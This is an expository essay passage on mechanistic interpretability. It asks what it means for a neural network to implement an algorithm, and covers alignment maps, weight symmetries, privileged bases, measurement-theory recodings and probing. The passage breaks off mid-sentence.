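# Which transformations may be ignored when we say a neural network implements a known algorithm

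## What does it mean to say that a network implements an algorithm?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and usually applies a simple non-linear rule such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, one per neuron. The whole list that a layer produces for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A small network with two layers between input and output computes

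h₁ = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(h₁W₂ + b₂), y = h₂W₃ + b₃

where x is the input, the W's are weights and the b's are constants. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come out right on a set of examples. Nobody writes the intermediate steps, so a researcher can read every number in a trained network and still not know by what method it reaches its answers.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the method a network uses, and its findings often take the form "this network implements algorithm X". Each of the algorithm's variables is usually spread across many neurons, and researchers find it only after rotating, relabelling or otherwise re-expressing the activations. They choose how much re-expression to allow, and what the finding means depends on that choice. Philosophers have argued for decades over the same choice for brains and computers.

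### Function and algorithm

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a procedure for getting from one to the other. In an example from *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024), a network learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and add two, add one and double the sum, or have memorised the four answers. Testing it on new inputs can reveal memorisation but can't distinguish the other two procedures, because 2x+2 and 2(x+1) are equal for every x. They differ only in their intermediate values. For the input 3, the first procedure produces 6 before the final answer, and the second produces 4. Most accounts of implementation therefore depend on whether parts inside the network correspond to the algorithm's steps.

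Interpretability researchers have closely studied a richer example, the hierarchical equality task. The psychologist David Premack introduced it in 1983 as a test of abstract reasoning in animals. The input is two pairs of items, and the task is to decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. For items w, x, y and z, the answer is (w = x) = (y = z). So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false.

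Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the natural solution as a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs agree and 0 when they differ. With four binary items A1 to A4, the circuit is

B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), C = XNOR(B1, B2).

B1 and B2 are high-level variables, meaning intermediate quantities in the proposed algorithm. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the answer C is 0.

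A lookup table with sixteen rows, one for each possible input, gives the same answers, but nothing in it stands for "the first two items are the same". The difference shows up when someone interferes with the computation. Forcing B2 from 0 to 1 flips the circuit's answer on every input where B2 was 0. The table has no single value that can be changed to do this, so its rows must be edited one at a time. With n possible items, the table also needs n⁴ rows, while the circuit still makes three comparisons.

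Testing on new items helps here too. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, tested networks only on items that had never occurred in training, so a memorised table could not contain them. Networks that had learned only to tell same from different pairs solved the hierarchical task with no further training. This is strong evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out other procedures. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe two that also solve the task perfectly. One computes only the left equality before the last step, which does everything else. The other carries the first item forward and does all the comparing in the last step.

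### Equivalence classes and invariance

When we say that a network and a three-gate circuit share an algorithm, we treat two very different objects as the same. Mathematicians describe this kind of sameness with an equivalence relation, which meets three conditions: every object is equivalent to itself; if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a; and if a is equivalent to b and b is equivalent to c, then a is equivalent to c. An equivalence relation divides a collection into non-overlapping sets, called equivalence classes, whose members count as the same.

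Many such relations are possible on computer programs. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2006) places them between two extremes. At one extreme, no two programs count as the same, so every program is its own algorithm. At the other, all programs that compute the same function count as the same, so quicksort and mergesort would be one algorithm, as would the three-gate circuit and its lookup table. To say that a network implements an algorithm, we need a relation between these extremes.

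A verdict about which algorithm a network implements is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation does not change the verdict. Suppose a network's first layer has no ReLU and no added constants. Replacing W₁ with W₁R and W₂ with R⁻¹W₂, where R is a rotation, generally changes the first layer's activations but not the network's outputs, because R and R⁻¹ cancel. A verdict that is invariant to rotation must therefore put both networks in the same class. More generally, if a set of transformations includes doing nothing, the inverse of each member and every composition of members, then "b can be reached from a by a transformation in the set" is an equivalence relation. Rotations form such a set, as do invertible linear maps and bijections (all one-to-one relabellings). Choosing which transformations to ignore therefore amounts to choosing the equivalence classes.

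### The form of an implementation claim

Recent definitions of implementation share a structure but use different terms. For Geiger, Harding and Icard, a system implements an algorithm if its variables can be re-expressed, using some transformation from a class C, so that they can be grouped into the algorithm's variables with all cause-and-effect relations intact. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) say that a setting of a network's weights implements an algorithm if, under some alignment in a class Π, the algorithm describes the network faithfully to within a stated error. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split an explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the mapping). They call a mapping consistent if running the network forward and then translating the result gives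 the same outcome as translating first and then running the algorithm.

Written out, the common form is this:

network N implements algorithm A if there is a map φ in the class 𝒱 such that N, read through φ, passes the test T against A.

Here φ is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that high-level variables can be located in them, and 𝒱 is the admissible class, the set of alignment maps that the analysis allows. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm has to specify the algorithm, the admissible class, and the test. Specifying the algorithm means giving more than the function (w = x) = (y = z), which does not include the intermediate variables B1 and B2. Specifying the test includes stating which inputs it runs on and how much error is allowed. A common test is the interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state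 from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Morrison proposes a criterion that doesn't require a map between the network and the algorithm. He identifies the algorithm by how quickly the network learns related tasks. He trained two networks of identical shape on 2x+2 from different starting weights. One was then faster at learning functions such as 4x+4, which takes a single change to 2(x+1), and the other was faster at functions such as 4x+2, which takes a single change to 2x+2. This criterion avoids the search for parts, but it makes the algorithm a network implements depend on its learning rule and training data, as Morrison accepts. It also groups networks into classes by learning speed, so we must still choose which networks to count as the same.

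### A class that is too narrow and a class that is too wide

The definition requires only that some admissible map exist. Enlarging the class of admissible maps can therefore turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, because any map that worked before is still available. A class that is too large can lead us to accept a false claim that a network implements an algorithm, and one that is too small can lead us to reject a true one.

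Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the narrow error with a two-neuron network for logical AND. The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees and then sums:

h₁ = x₁cos 20° − x₂sin 20°, h₂ = x₁sin 20° + x₂cos 20°, output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

where a positive output means true. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose an analyst allows only maps that assign one variable to each neuron, with h₁ for the first input and h₂ for the second. The analyst runs the network on (0, 1), then overwrites h₁ with 0.60, the value it takes on (1, 1). The algorithm, whose first variable has just become true, now predicts true. The network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false. The match fails, and the analyst concludes that the network does not implement AND over two separate variables. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly, and the same intervention then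 gives +0.08, true as predicted. The authors call the earlier negative verdict "spurious", since nothing but convention had favoured the neuron axes.

The same thing happened in a network they trained on the equality task. The answer is yes or no, so guessing would match the three-gate algorithm on about 50% of interventions. When B1 and B2 were assigned to groups of neurons, the best alignment from an exhaustive search matched it on 60%, and the neuron-aligned map closest to their learned rotation matched it on 73%. With a learned rotation, the match reached 100%.

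In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show the opposite error on the same task. They used a flexible non-linear network as the alignment map for a small, untrained network with random weights. The match with the three-gate algorithm rose above 80%. An untrained network has not learned to compare anything, so most of that success must come from the map. Triviality arguments in philosophy concern the extreme case of this problem, where the standard is so loose that almost any system implements almost any computation.

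Careful people disagree about some cases that fall between these clear errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes D1 = XNOR(A1, A2), computes the final answer D2 directly from all four items, and outputs D2. Nothing in it compares the third and fourth items on their own. Yet XNOR(D1, D2) always equals B2, so relabelling the pair (D1, D2) as (D1, XNOR(D1, D2)) turns this circuit into the three-gate one. The circuit therefore implements the three-gate algorithm if the admissible class contains all one-to-one relabellings, but not if it contains only renamings of individual variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept it as an implementation. They concede that many readers will feel it uses another method, and they attribute that feeling to a sense of what makes a good explanation. This does not settle the dispute, because people usually say that a network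 implements an algorithm in order to explain something.

### Why no single standard will do

In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no equivalence relation answers the title question. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a precise one. If they are right, we can't settle such cases by first finding a relation that tells us when two algorithms are the same.

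Blass and colleagues' leading example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The textbook version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. Starting from 48 and 18, it obtains the remainders 12, 6 and 0, and returns 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, passing through (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6). Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who cannot yet divide can carry it out. On a machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two versions count as the same algorithm depends on the purpose. Someone running the program may care about time or memory, while someone using it in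 a proof cares about the idea behind it.

Even for one person with one purpose, "is the same algorithm as" may not be an equivalence relation. One can sort a stack of exam papers by splitting it into piles, sorting each pile by insertion, and merging the piles. With one paper per pile this is mergesort, and with a single pile it is insertion sort. Each small change in pile size looks like a detail, but enough of them turn one algorithm into the other. The same problem arises whenever a test for comparing networks allows some error. If one network agrees with a second on 95% of inputs, and the second agrees with a third on 95%, the first and third may agree on only 90%. "Matches to within 5%" is therefore not an equivalence relation, and a chain of close matches can connect very different networks.

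Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, objects to equivalence classes of programs for another reason. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the division version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The converse is false, because a program may find remainders by long division. Implementation therefore orders algorithms from specific to general, and a single program implements many of them. Such an ordering can still be used to define an equivalence. Sun and Toneva in effect do this when they count two algorithmic descriptions of networks as equivalent if every network that implements either also implements the other. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm are not equivalent by that standard. But the standard is relative, like the others, because which networks implement a description depends on which alignments are allowed.

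For networks, we therefore have to decide the purpose before choosing which class of transformations to ignore. An engineer who wants to change a network's answers by editing B2 needs a map that supports intervention. A psychologist who wants to predict how the network will treat arrows from how it handles faces needs a map that still works on arrows. Someone comparing speed may care whether B1 takes one layer or three, which the other two can ignore.

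A network may therefore implement more than one algorithm. This can be harmless, as when one description is a more detailed version of another, but it is less so when the descriptions conflict. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and tested two candidate algorithms with different intermediate steps. Both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Likewise, a perfect score for the three-gate circuit would not rule out a rival algorithm until someone had run the same test on the rival with the same admissible class.

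## Which relabellings and changes of basis should a claim ignore?

Some networks differ only in how their neurons are numbered. If we reverse the order of the neurons in a layer and reorder the weights to match, the weight matrices change but the output stays the same on every input. A claim that was true before the reversal and false after it would be a claim about the numbering. Any admissible class should therefore contain the weight-space symmetries, which are rules for changing the weights that leave every output unchanged, whatever the starting weights.

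That last condition keeps the class small. A network that has memorised the hierarchical equality task and one that solves it with three comparisons may give the same outputs, but only because of their particular weights. A symmetry, by contrast, depends only on the architecture, and it matches every intermediate value in one network with an intermediate value in the other, so an intervention on one has an exact counterpart in the other.

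### Symmetries of the weights

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the network's output if the weights are reordered to match. For a hidden layer h = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁) that feeds an output y = hW₂ + b₂, a permutation matrix P reorders the neurons when W₁ becomes W₁P, b₁ becomes b₁P, and W₂ becomes P⁻¹W₂. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so ReLU(zP) = ReLU(z)P, and P cancels against P⁻¹. The same argument works for any function applied entry by entry. This argument fails when another part of the network depends on the same ordering. Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output entry by entry, so both vectors need the same reordering. *GradMetaNet* (2025) describes how this ties together the permutations of different layers in a transformer.

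ReLU also allows positive rescaling. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. This fails for negative c. If c = −1 and z = 3, ReLU(cz) is 0 but c·ReLU(z) is −3. Curved functions such as tanh don't allow rescaling, because tanh(2z) is not 2tanh(z). But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so we can flip the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights together. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) credits Sussmann with proving in 1992 that permutations and sign flips are the only weight changes that preserve the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons.

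If a linear change of basis mixes neurons before a ReLU, the new outputs are not a linear function of the old ones. Suppose a new neuron receives a mixture a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ of two old inputs, and its output equals a fixed mixture b₁ReLU(z₁) + b₂ReLU(z₂) of the two old outputs. On the input (−1, 0), both old outputs are zero, so ReLU(−a₁) must be zero and a₁ can't be negative. On (1, 0), we get b₁ = a₁. The same holds for a₂ and b₂. On (1, −t) with t positive, the mixture of old outputs is a₁, but the new neuron gives ReLU(a₁ − ta₂), which is smaller than a₁ if both coefficients are positive. One of them must therefore be zero, so the new neuron is a rescaled copy of an old one.

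Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens (pieces of text), have far more freedom. A head multiplies one token's vector xᵢ by a query matrix W_Q and another's vector xⱼ by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of the results is a score for how strongly the first token draws on the second:

sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q)(xⱼW_K)ᵀ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ.

The attention score depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q with W_QM and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, because M cancels in the product. This can rotate, stretch or shear the queries and keys without changing the output, so a claim about "the third coordinate of the query" is meaningless until we fix M. We can similarly transform the matrices that carry content from one token to another, and we can reorder the heads. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion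 Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes these symmetries and adds that rotary position encodings restrict them. These encodings rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, which puts a rotation R between W_Q and W_Kᵀ. M then cancels only if MRM⁻¹ = R for every distance between tokens. If each pair rotates at its own rate, M can rotate or scale a pair but cannot mix it with another.

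Between layers, a transformer keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through weight matrices and adds its result back. Many current models first rescale what they read with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its d entries:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖.

A rotation R does not change the length ‖x‖, so RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R. *ARO* (2026) uses this to derive a symmetry of the whole model. If we replace every matrix W that reads from the residual stream with R⁻¹W, and every matrix W that writes to it (including the embedding matrix) with WR, the rotations cancel and the model's output stays the same.

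In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks the symmetry. With gains of 1 and 3, rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the diagonal matrix of gains into one with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which one gain per coordinate can't represent. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix first restores the symmetry, because it sets every gain to 1 without changing the outputs. Sweeney proves that if the gains stay where they are, the only rotations and reflections that work are signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip some of their signs. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalisation layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

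LayerNorm, an older alternative, subtracts the mean before rescaling, so flipping the signs of individual coordinates can change the network's output. For example, it turns (3, 1), whose mean is 2, into (1, −1). For us to ignore a flip of the second sign, LayerNorm would have to turn (3, −1) into (1, 1), but it gives (1, −1) again. In Sweeney's numerical tests across seven models, allowed relabellings changed the scores behind the predictions by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by 105.8.

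Getting the symmetry wrong has practical consequences. Sweeney relabelled the residual stream of a language model and then tried to move an adapter, a small set of weight changes for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, to the relabelled copy. Accuracy was 94.4% with the right permutation and signs, compared with 94.5% originally, but only 52.3% with the right permutation and no signs, which was no better than the model without the adapter. A statement such as "coordinate 17 encodes sentiment" is therefore incomplete without a basis.

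### Privileged bases

A privileged basis is a set of axes, usually the individual neurons, that the architecture or training singles out. Functions such as ReLU create one because they act on each neuron separately, as the calculation with a₁ and a₂ showed. In trained transformers, the coordinates of the residual stream are also privileged, even though no such function acts on the stream directly to single them out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) rules out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models at the time.

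An optimizer uses gradients, which show how the error responds to each weight, to change the weights. Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the first step depends on little but the gradient's sign. If the gradient for two weights is (5, 0) and the step size is 0.1, Adam first moves the weights by 0.1 along the first axis. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3, 4), the same movement would be (0.06, 0.08), but Adam moves the weights in a different direction, by (0.1, 0.1). *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes a thought experiment in which we rotate a network's parameters, train it, and rotate them back. Gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

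*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) runs a version of this test on attention heads, using pairs of transformers that start out identical except for a rotation of the queries and keys in each head, so both compute the same function. Gradient descent kept the pairs together, but Adam separated them at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than it separated a pair that differed by random noise of size 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the query-key products of the Adam-trained pairs differed by 56%. Singh also proves that an update rule that applies one fixed function to each entry of the current gradient respects rotations only if that function is linear. Adam still respects signed permutations, because it squares each gradient entry separately, so the order of the entries doesn't matter and squaring removes their signs.

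Two further results support Elhage and colleagues' suspicion of Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient into another basis, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the step back. Models trained this way performed just as well, and their hidden activations had a kurtosis near 3, the value for a normal distribution, so the extreme values that mark out particular coordinates had largely disappeared. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, however, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that random rotations of the parameter space made Adam train transformers less well, while some structured rotations did no harm or even helped.

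When a network has a privileged basis, it makes sense to look for variables along the axes first. But the privileged basis doesn't justify saying that a rotated copy of the trained network implements a different algorithm, because the copy does the same thing on every input and under every matching intervention. Claims about learning are an exception, because two rotated copies may learn at different speeds under Adam and so could count as implementing different algorithms by Morrison's learning-speed criterion.

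Analysts often go beyond the symmetries and ignore any invertible linear map of a layer's activations, even directly after a ReLU. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, report a dispute over this. Raghu and colleagues defended the practice, arguing that the next layer, being linear, could always undo the map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is not invariant to such maps, and that ignoring them erases too many differences when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, an invertible linear map can carry almost any set of activations to almost any other. The objection seems right about small samples. The defence has some force too, since the next layer uses its input only through weighted sums, but for a ReLU layer this doesn't show that the two sets of activations come from equivalent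 weights.

### Recoding a single variable

A rotation changes the axes, and neighbouring weights can compensate for it, but a recoding changes the values of a variable. Suppose an algorithm uses a price x, and the network has x³ along some direction where we expected x. Neither a change of axes nor the next weight matrix alone can turn x³ back into x, because both are linear. (Researchers disagree about how often trained networks store variables in such non-linear ways.) Whether the recoding matters depends on what the algorithm does with the price.

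Psychologists faced the same problem with sensations. From 1932 to 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science could not agree on whether anyone could measure loudness. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by classifying scales by how we can change their numbers without making them less useful. The last column below applies his classification to the steps of an algorithm.

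| Scale | Allowed replacements for x | Stevens's example | Steps that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football players | testing whether x = y |
| Ordinal | any increasing function of x | hardness of minerals | comparing x with y, or with a threshold |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius | averaging |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | length | adding |

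A monotone reparametrization replaces a quantity with an order-preserving function of it, such as its logarithm or cube. If f is increasing, then x > t exactly when f(x) > f(t), so a threshold test gives the same answer if we also replace t with f(t). Comparing x with y gives the same answer if we apply the same f to both. If we square only the first number, 3 compared with 5 becomes 9 compared with 5, and the answer flips. The hierarchical equality task depends only on whether items are equal, so any one-to-one code for the items works, even one that doesn't preserve order, provided both members of a pair use the same code.

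Applying an increasing function to numbers preserves their order, but not always the order of their sums. For example, 1 + 6 is less than 4 + 4, but after squaring each number, 1 + 36 is more than 16 + 16. An increasing f satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all positive x and y only if it multiplies by a constant. So a network that stores the cubes of x and y can still compare x and y by comparing the cubes, but if it adds the cubes, it computes x³ + y³ rather than the cube of x + y.

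Stevens classified scales but did not explain where they come from. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971) helped explain this in their work on the foundations of measurement, and Narens and Luce (1986) review the theory in *Measurement*. It starts from objects that we can order and combine, such as rods, which we can compare side by side and join end to end. Write x∘y for the rod made by joining x and y. A measurement is a function φ from rods to numbers such that x is at least as long as y exactly when φ(x) ≥ φ(y), and φ(x∘y) = φ(x) + φ(y). Under suitable conditions on the rods, any two such functions differ only by a constant factor, which is why length is a ratio scale. A measurement in this sense closely resembles an alignment map from a network to an algorithm.

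### Two ways to turn multiplication into addition

A recoding can also exchange one operation for another. Since log(xy) = log x + log y, we can multiply positive numbers by adding their logarithms, as a slide rule does. To multiply 8 by 4, we add their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 2, to get 5, and compute 2⁵ = 32. Zero has no logarithm, and negative numbers need a separate record of their signs. For positive numbers, though, "adds, up to monotone reparametrization" and "multiplies, up to monotone reparametrization" are the same claim. Narens and Luce point out that physicists usually write laws that can take either form as products, while psychologists and economists write them as sums.

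The second example uses whole numbers. In arithmetic modulo 11 we keep only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 1. The powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6, after which they return to 1. Every non-zero remainder appears once. The discrete logarithm of a remainder to base 2 is the power of 2 that produces it:

| Remainder modulo 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
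|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm, base 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Multiplying remainders now amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1 modulo 11. The logarithms of 3 and 4 are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. This is 0 modulo 10, the logarithm of 1, so 3 × 4 is 1 modulo 11.

This relabelling does not preserve order, since it sends 3 to 8 and 4 to 2, so in Stevens's terms it is a relabelling of names. But of the 3,628,800 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 9 to the ten remainders, only four turn multiplication into addition when both inputs and the output use the same assignment. These four are the logarithms to base 2, 6, 7 and 8.

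Some operations cannot be turned into one another by relabelling their elements. For example, multiplication modulo 8 on the remainders 1, 3, 5 and 7 has four elements, as does addition modulo 4. Multiplying any of those remainders by itself gives 1, but adding an element to itself modulo 4 can give different results, since 0 + 0 is 0 and 1 + 1 is 2. No choice of labels removes this difference, so it would be false to call this multiplication addition modulo 4.

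### What "adds, up to monotone reparametrization" still excludes

For quantities on a continuous scale, a theorem of János Aczél settles which operations are addition in disguise. Let ∘ combine any two numbers in an interval of the real line into a third number in the same interval. Suppose it has three properties:

- It is continuous, so small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the result.
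- It is associative: (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z).
- It is cancellative: if x∘y = x∘z then y = z, and likewise on the other side.

Then there is a continuous, strictly monotone function φ such that

x∘y = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + φ(y)).

Conversely, any operation of this form has all three properties. Abel had proved an earlier version for differentiable operations, according to *Square Roots and Continuity in Strictly Linearly Ordered Semigroups on Real Intervals* (Glück, 2014).

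Couceiro and Marichal (2011) construct φ in a proof in *Aczélian n-ary semigroups*. They choose a reference element c and set φ(c) = 1. To find φ(x), they combine several copies of x and count how many copies of c it takes to exceed the result. For multiplication with c = 2 and x = 3, five copies of 3 give 243, which lies between seven copies of 2 (128) and eight (256), so φ(3) lies between 7/5 and 8/5. Using more copies narrows the range towards log₂ 3, about 1.585. Apart from the choice of unit, φ is unique. An analyst who allows one monotone recoding, shared by both inputs and the output, therefore has very little room to fit that recoding to the data.

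| Operation | Recoding that turns it into addition | If none, what fails |
|---|---|---|
| xy, for positive numbers | log x | |
| √(x² + y²), for x, y ≥ 0 | x² | |
| (x + y)/(1 + xy), for numbers between −1 and 1 | artanh x | |
| max(x, y) | none | cancellation: max(5, 2) = max(5, 3) |
| xy, for all real numbers | none | cancellation: 0 × 2 = 0 × 3 |
| (x + y)/2 | none | associativity: averaging 0, 4 and 8 gives 5 or 3, depending on the order |
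| x − y | none | associativity: (5 − 3) − 1 = 1, but 5 − (3 − 1) = 3 |

In special relativity, two speeds x and y combine to give (x + y)/(1 + xy), with the speed of light set to 1. Two speeds of 0.5 therefore combine to give 0.8. Narens and Luce use this case to show that even the choice of numbers in physics is partly a convention. We could measure speeds so that they add, but light would then have infinite speed, and speed would no longer be distance divided by time.

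Averages and differences are on the excluded list only because both inputs and the output share one recoding. If we double the output, an average becomes a sum, and if we replace y with −y, so does a difference. Networks often store their inputs and outputs in different ways, so an analyst may well want to allow separate recodings f, g and h:

h(z) = f(x) + g(y), where z is the output.

Associativity no longer makes sense, because the output is on a different scale from the inputs, so we can't feed it back in. The theory of conjoint measurement, which Debreu published in 1960 and Luce and Tukey developed independently in 1964, gives the conditions that replace it. These conditions depend only on the order of the outputs, so we can check them without knowing f, g or h.

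One condition is independence. If raising x from 1 to 2 raises the output for one value of y, it must do so for every value of y. This rules out XOR, where raising x raises the output when y is 0 and lowers it when y is 1. Another is double cancellation. Write (x, y) ~ (x′, y′) when two pairs of inputs give equal outputs. The condition is that

if (a, r) ~ (c, q) and (c, p) ~ (b, r), then (a, p) ~ (b, q).

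A sum must satisfy double cancellation. The two assumptions are f(a) + g(r) = f(c) + g(q) and f(c) + g(p) = f(b) + g(r). When we add them, f(c) and g(r) cancel, leaving f(a) + g(p) = f(b) + g(q). (This version with equalities is also called the Thomsen condition, and another version uses inequalities.) According to Narens and Luce, a sum exists if independence and double cancellation hold, the outputs form a consistent ranking, we can offset any change in one input by changing the other, and no difference is infinitely larger than another.

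Double cancellation excludes functions that closely resemble addition. For example, F(x, y) = x + y + min(x, y), with x and y non-negative, is continuous, treats both inputs alike, and increases whenever either input increases. A ReLU network can compute it exactly as 2x + y − ReLU(x − y). F(0, 3) and F(1, 1) are both 3, and F(1, 5) and F(2, 3) are both 7. If relabelling could turn F into a sum, F(0, 5) and F(2, 1) would have to be equal, but they are 5 and 4, so no choice of f, g and increasing h turns this network into an adder. The test needs at least three values of each input, so it excludes nothing when an algorithm has only true-or-false variables.

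### When the relabelling does part of the computation

The exclusions depend on h being monotone. Suppose x and y are digits from 0 to 9, recoded by the increasing functions f(x) = x and g(y) = 10y. The sum x + 10y is a different number from 0 to 99 for each pair, so if h can be any table with 100 entries, it can turn the sum into any function of x and y, such as whether x divides y. The description "adds two recoded numbers and relabels the result" is then true of every function of two digits, even though the table does nearly all the computation.

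Requiring a relabelling to be reversible is not enough, because a reversible relabelling can still perform part of the computation. The relabelling that turns Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit of D1 and D2 into the three-gate one loses no information, but it carries out one of the three comparisons in the proposed algorithm. Requiring it to recode each variable separately is not enough either, because taking logarithms does that and still turns multiplication into addition.

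A better test is whether the claim's steps can run directly on the recoded values. Equality tests work on any one-to-one code, comparisons work on any increasing code, and sums work on any rescaled code. Rotations of the residual stream pass this test because the weight matrices that read the stream absorb them without an extra step. If the values must be converted first, the conversion is a step of the algorithm, so the claim should include it and the analyst should be able to show where in the network it happens.

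Suppose two networks multiply modulo 11. The first does it by adding logarithms. Given 3 and 4, its early layers convert them to their discrete logarithms, 8 and 2, a later layer adds these modulo 10 to get 0, and the last layer converts 0 back to 1. The second network has memorised all 100 products. If an analyst relabels its inputs and outputs with their discrete logarithms, the memorised table becomes exactly the addition table modulo 10, even though the network never adds anything. Here the analyst supplies the logarithms, whereas the first network computes them itself.

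With ten remainders, a short table is enough to convert each one to its discrete logarithm. For primes with hundreds of digits, adding two logarithms is still easy, but finding them is so hard that cryptographers have relied on the difficulty since the 1970s. Treating the conversion as a relabelling would then leave out nearly all of the computation.

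## What does a successful probe show?

A network that multiplies by adding logarithms must hold the logarithms somewhere. Researchers usually look for such variables with a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from a representation. Suppose we want to know whether a network trained on the hierarchical equality task represents B1, the variable for whether the first two items are equal. We run the network on many inputs, record the vector of activations at one layer for each input, and label each vector with the correct value of B1. We then train a classifier on most of these vectors, without changing the network's weights, and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well, people often say the layer "encodes" B1.

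A linear probe multiplies the representation h by a matrix A and adds constants b, which gives one score for each possible value of the variable:

scores = hA + b.

A linear probe computes a score for each label as a linear function of the network's activations h, and predicts the label with the highest score. A multilayer probe is itself a small neural network, such as ReLU(hW₁)W₂. When we choose between a linear and a multilayer probe, we also choose which differences between networks to ignore.

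### What a probe's architecture ignores

If we replace every representation h with hM, where M is an invertible matrix, we can replace a linear probe's weight matrix A with M⁻¹A and get the same scores. The probe's best possible accuracy is therefore invariant to invertible linear maps. The accuracy it reaches in practice may change, because training often penalises large weights and the probe needs larger weights to read a direction that M has shrunk. If the probe can be any function f, its best possible accuracy is invariant to every bijection φ, because f∘φ⁻¹ gives the same output on φ(h) as f gives on h.

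The set of allowed probes thus plays the same role as the admissible class 𝒱 in an implementation claim. The main difference is that a probe needs to output only one variable and may discard everything else, whereas an alignment map must be invertible.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's disputed circuit stores D1 and D2, and B2 equals XNOR(D1, D2). A linear probe on D1 and D2 can get B2 right for at most three of their four combinations, or 75% of the time if the combinations are equally common. A probe with one hidden layer can get all four right. We would therefore conclude that B2 is missing at this point in the circuit if we used the linear probe, but present if we used the multilayer probe.

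### The information-theoretic objection

One might expect the most powerful probe to be the best, because it misses the least. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, follow this thought to an awkward conclusion. They take the goal of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

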